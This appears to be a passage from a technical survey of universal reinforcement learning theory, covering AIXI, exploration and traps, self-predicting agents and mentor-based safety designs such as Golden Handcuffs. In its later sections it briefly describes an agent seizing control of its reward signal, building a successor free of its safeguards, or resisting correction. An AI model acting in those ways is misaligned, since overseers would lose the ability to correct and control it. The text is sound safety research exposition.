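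Ryabko offers a compromise, which he calls the middle case. It assumes that some model in the class predicts the data with vanishing average loss, but not that any model is the true process. He proved that if any predictor can match this success on all such data, a mixture over the class can too, though only in the limit. Such a predictor exists for processes with finite memory, but not for stationary processes, because these include a good predictor for every individual sequence. For a given sequence, one such process uses a counter that moves from j to j + 1 with probability j²/(j+1)², otherwise returns to 1, and outputs the sequence's j-th symbol whenever it is at j. This process is stationary if started in its long-run distribution. The probability that it runs from 1 through the next n steps without a reset is 1/(n+1)², so its loss on the sequence is at most 2 log(n+1) bits plus a constant.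 A solution to the middle case would therefore have to predict every sequence, which is impossible.

None of this carries over directly to agents. In his book, Ryabko names two obstacles that mixtures don't easily remove: traps, and the need to explore to see the relevant data at all. He conjectures that all other problems of inference, including reinforcement learning, might be reduced to the basic problems of prediction, exploration and hypothesis testing.

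### When the agent is part of the world

Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies idealised agents, came to the non-realizable case by another route. An AI system is part of the world it has to predict, and so are its copies, its successors and any other AI systems it deals with. AIXI's hypotheses include no world that contains AIXI itself. Adding the missing worlds to the list doesn't settle the matter, since an agent that plans over the longer list may be harder to compute than anything on it. The theorem that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth applies only if the true world is on the list, so here it gives a designer no assurance about what the agent will come to believe about its copies, its overseers or itself. The inequality for components still applies, but it helps only if some computable model predicts these other agents well.

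Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, which requires each player's beliefs to give some weight to what the other players will actually do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) set out the requirements for a class of models that would meet this condition. The class should contain every computable world, as well as every world made up of a computable environment and agents that plan with a mixture over this same class. It should otherwise be as small as possible.

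Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make such a class possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, and this avoids a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles in 2016 to build a class of environments that can contain other agents of the same kind.

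In that construction the agent still stands outside the environment it models. Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, remove this separation. Their agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They adapt reflective oracles to this setting and also define a new oracle, which answers questions about the forecasts of the agent's own mixture. The mixture averages over machines that can consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers depend on themselves. The main technical result is that a consistent set of answers exists. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its forecasts converge to the truth, even when several such agents are predicting one another.

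All agents that use the new oracle must share the same prior, and each can query it only a limited number of times per action, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles have neither restriction, but they may arbitrarily assign the probability that a computation never finishes to either answer.

An agent behaves differently when its models include the agent itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory prescribes defection even against an exact copy of oneself. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it may cooperate.

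Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are uncomputable, and they expect that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, so part of their agreement is built in. How an agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals remains open. Correct forecasts also don't guarantee good actions, because an agent's prior can still lead it to expect disaster from any departure from its present policy, so it never finds out otherwise. The paper cites Hutter's 2002 theorem but nothing by Ryabko. Its conclusion, reached from a different starting point, is close to his advice that the class should be large enough to contain the truth.

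Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, does without complete models. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible history, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and specifies only what they have in common. For example, the hypothesis "every odd-numbered symbol is 0" can be true even if no program could generate the even-numbered symbols. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case the hypothesis allows. In favourable cases, it can learn to do at least as well as the true partial hypotheses on its list guarantee, without any hypothesis having to describe the whole world, including the agent itself.

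Ryabko's suggestion to let the unknown parts of a process be arbitrary is similar to modelling them as fair coin flips. The two approaches give nearly the same predictions under log loss, since fair coin flips are also the best forecast against the worst case. But they can lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent may bet on one of the arbitrary symbols, winning 3 if it is 1 and losing 2 if it is 0. An agent that models the symbol as a coin flip expects to gain half a unit and accepts, while an agent that plans for the worst case declines. The second agent is protected against an opponent who controls the symbol, but it also turns down good bets when there is no opponent. Its guarantee also depends on its hypotheses, so if the worst case they allow is a reward of zero, it is guaranteed no more than that.

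## 2010 to 2026: optimal universal agents, the danger of exploration and safer designs

Ryabko and Hutter compared an agent's performance with the best long-run reward attainable from the start. No agent can meet this standard in all computable environments. Theorists who wanted results for AIXI's full class turned to asymptotic optimality, which builds on a more lenient standard that Hutter had suggested. It compares the agent with the best policy from its current history. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that even an agent that deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" would count as asymptotically optimal, and they see no way to avoid this when learning in environments with traps.

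### Strong and weak optimality

Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails even this lenient test, because in some environments it stops exploring too early. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could pass. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best policy's tends to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly so if the gap tends to zero on average over time. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. For example, it could make one at each of steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 1,000 in the first million steps.

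They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none, and the agent discounts by 0.99, so a reward k steps away counts 0.99^k as much as one now. An agent that plays down 29 times in a row loses about a quarter of its value, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often. Suppose it never does so after step T. Another computable environment is identical up to step T, but from then on, playing down 29 times in a row leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent is deterministic and sees the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way in both and never finds the larger reward. Its value is at most 1/2, when about 3/4 was available.

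Weak optimality is possible for deterministic environments and a fixed discount. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as if the true environment is the first one on its list that fits the history. At each step k it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log k steps. This adds up to about a hundred random actions in the first million steps, and the bursts keep occurring and getting longer. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, even weak optimality can be out of reach, because a worthwhile test may then take as long as the agent has already been running, as in Ryabko and Hutter's Proposition 11. Lattimore and Hutter cite the 2008 paper for its methods rather than for this proposition, because they expected those methods to extend their agent to environments that involve chance.

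In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon stays bounded. This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, whose proof needs a step T after which the agent never makes the long test. For an agent that acts partly at random, there may be no such step. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of exploring tends to zero, and so does the expected loss. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring.

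That schedule alone would almost never produce 29 exploratory moves in a row. The agent, called Inq, therefore plans expeditions of every length m, each designed to reveal as much as possible about which environment is real. At each step it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)). As long as Inq expects substantial information from expeditions of some length, it keeps a real chance of completing one. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring tends to zero. For a 29-step expedition the maximum is about one in 25,000, and Inq has to choose the expedition again at every step, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any realistic lifetime.

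### A prior that prevents learning

AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploration look worthwhile. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The prior assigns 99% to the hypothesis that any other action leads to zero reward forever, and 1% to the hypothesis that it leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. The expected reward for trying something else is 0.01 per step, so AIXI stays put. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for staying, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million steps, and AIXI never learns whether the optimistic hypothesis is true.

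In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter proved that such a prior exists for any computable policy. They add to AIXI's usual mixture an environment that imitates the mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. With suitable weights, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from doing so. For ε = 0.01, the added environment has a weight of about 99% at every step.

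In prediction this prior would be almost harmless. The original mixture keeps a weight of 1/200, so the forecaster loses fewer than 8 extra bits in total. But an agent with the same prior may follow an arbitrary rule forever. If its reward depends on predicting bits, for example, it may get only a third of them right, while guessing by coin flip would get half right. The threat works only on an agent that looks ahead, so an agent that cares only about the next reward still predicts well.

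AIXI is also guaranteed to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because whenever a rival departs from a given policy, some environment in that class rewards the policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes weak asymptotic optimality as the only non-trivial and non-subjective criterion then known for general environments, and AIXI does not meet it.

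### Thompson sampling

One remedy is to let the agent occasionally act on unlikely hypotheses. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for about as long as its horizon, and then draws again. In the example above, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the optimistic hypothesis, so the agent tries another action after about a hundred draws on average. It then finds the reward if there is one, but is ruined if the threat is real.

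For any countable class that contains the true environment, the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than strong optimality, because large shortfalls may recur forever in a single run as long as their probability at each time tends to zero.

The theorem does not account for reward lost to traps. In HeavenHell with equal weights, Thompson sampling makes the wrong first move half the time. It still counts as optimal after that move, even though its regret against the best policy from the start grows by 1 at every step. Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than time if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets minor conditions.

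Their definition of recoverable, which Leike also uses in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares two agents at step t. One has played as badly as possible and now switches to the optimal policy, and the other has played optimally throughout. The difference between their expected discounted values must tend to zero as t grows. Ryabko and Hutter require only that the best upper limiting average stay attainable, however long the recovery takes. Leike's condition, like value-stability, limits the reward lost during recovery, but measures that loss against the agent's horizon. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, a one-step detour loses a hundredth of the agent's value whether it happens at step ten or step ten million, so the condition fails. If the horizon keeps growing, the same detour loses a smaller and smaller fraction. The bandit whose arms the agent can descend only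 one at a time is recoverable in Ryabko and Hutter's sense, but not in Leike's unless the horizon grows at least in proportion to time.

Leike and colleagues do cite Ryabko's later work with Maillard and others, for its T^(2/3) regret bound with infinitely many state summaries.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) showed that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including any that would destroy it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from this result.

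The argument resembles the 2011 proof. Suppose the best attainable value is 0.9, and from some step on the agent never plays b straight after a, but keeps playing a. Another computable environment is the same up to that step, but afterwards gives the maximum reward of 1 forever once the agent plays a and then b. The agent's history fits both environments. In the second, its value would be at least 0.1 below the best attainable each time it had just played a, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To be optimal in both, it has to keep trying b after a. The argument extends to longer sequences one action at a time. It assumes that the best attainable value stays below the maximum, because an agent that already gets the maximum has nothing better to find.

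*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own future reward for each action without modelling the environment. Its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum, provided its hypotheses include the right predictor. To achieve this, it acts at random with a fixed probability at every step, forever. If that probability is 1% and there are two actions, each has at least a 0.5% chance at every step. A fatal sequence of three moves that the agent would never choose deliberately will then occur within about eight million steps on average.

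The agent cannot learn which sequences are fatal without trying them. Ryabko and Hutter's Theorem 6 guarantees only what remains attainable after the worst possible moves. An agent needs outside information to do better.

### Agents with advisers

In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proposed delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand individual actions to an adviser. For finite Markov decision processes and finitely many hypotheses, Kosoy proved a regret bound that holds even when there are traps. The bound assumes that the adviser avoids traps and has some chance of choosing a good action. Cohen and Hutter (2020) dropped the Markov assumption and proposed an agent that plans for the worst of its plausible models and asks a mentor for help. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent's performance eventually matches the mentor's, but with no bound on how long this takes.

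Golden Handcuffs is a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent considers −L unlikely in familiar situations. It cannot rule it out in new ones, where it has little to gain and much to lose. If the probability of receiving −L forever is p, the agent's expected value is at most

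1 − (L + 1)p.

When L is about a million, a probability of two in a million is enough to lower this to −1. A mentor, which may be a person or a trusted AI policy, then takes the next action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI does.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from what they do. A period of mentor control begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The mentors' share of steps tends to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, the chance near step one million is 1% per step and each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors control about 70% of all steps. Near step 10^12 they still control about 4%.

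Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps at which it trails that mentor by more than a fixed margin grows roughly like T^(2/3). Like asymptotic optimality, this theorem does not count reward already lost to a trap, because it compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's own current history. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can never exceed T because each is at most 1. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). If L is a million, that term alone is larger than T until about step 2 × 10^38, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then.

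### What the mentors protect against

Protection from traps comes from a separate safety theorem. It concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the agent's own planning never brings about E before a mentor has done so.

The proof uses a hypothesis that imitates the rest of the mixture until E first occurs and then predicts a reward of −L forever. Describing it takes only about K(E) bits more than describing the hypotheses it imitates, and nothing observed before E is evidence against it. Its weight therefore stays at least about 2^(−K(E)−C), however much the agent has learned. If L is large enough, even that small weight makes any action that triggers E look worse than −1. Leike and Hutter's bad prior also relies on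 a predicted penalty that the agent never tests, but their penalty can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, while this one keeps the agent away from events that its mentors have not caused.

The required penalty L doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If K(E) + C is 20, L must be about a million; if it is 100, L must be about 10^30. A larger L makes the agent defer more often and weakens the performance bound. The theorem also gives no protection against a catastrophe that leaves no trace in the agent's record until it is too late, or that only a long program could recognise. After mentors have triggered an event often enough, the agent may trigger it too.

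Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. The agent is uncomputable. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a beneficial achievement that no mentor could manage. The mentors must never cause a disaster, even when they take over in a situation they did not create. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentors may be unable to stop. The performance theorem, like most of the earlier guarantees, assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The paper builds on Hutter, Lattimore and Leike but does not cite Ryabko.

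### AIXI as a model for safety research

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation launched in July 2026 with Ebtekar among its researchers, aims to turn such results into methods for real systems. It studies risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and plans to test them later on agents built from large language models. Its founders argue that textbook reinforcement learning misses the central difficulty because it assumes there are no traps. They see the main question as how an agent can act competently on people's behalf without interfering with their ability to keep correcting it.

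Some critics think AIXI models the wrong problem. AIXI maximises a reward that it takes as given, whereas developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want. A powerful enough maximiser may seize control of the signal, but these critics attribute this to how the problem is posed. They prefer to model an assistance game, in which the agent tries to learn what a person wants and help them get it. Developers now mostly pretrain a model and then reward it on separate tasks, where they can judge the results fairly easily. The critics expect this practice to last because it keeps the signal meaningful.

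The founders reply that agents which pursue reward over long periods and keep learning after deployment will come to resemble AIXI as they become more capable. They concede that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. One of them defends the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model in which the problem of aligning a superintelligence arises.

Another objection is that the AIXI model seems to leave out inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its training rewards, because AIXI pursues reward by definition. Defenders answer that AIXI still has to learn how its rewards arise. With a bad enough prior, it could hold a false belief about this indefinitely, and from outside it would look like an agent with the wrong goal. They also suggest that a system trained on rewards across a great many tasks, and able to generalise well enough to be dangerous,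 would probably generalise towards seeking reward.

That last suggestion is a conjecture, and Golden Handcuffs depends on something like it. Its safety theorem applies to a planner that maximises expected reward and therefore avoids any risk of −L. A network that had learned to pursue something else would have no reason to avoid that risk.
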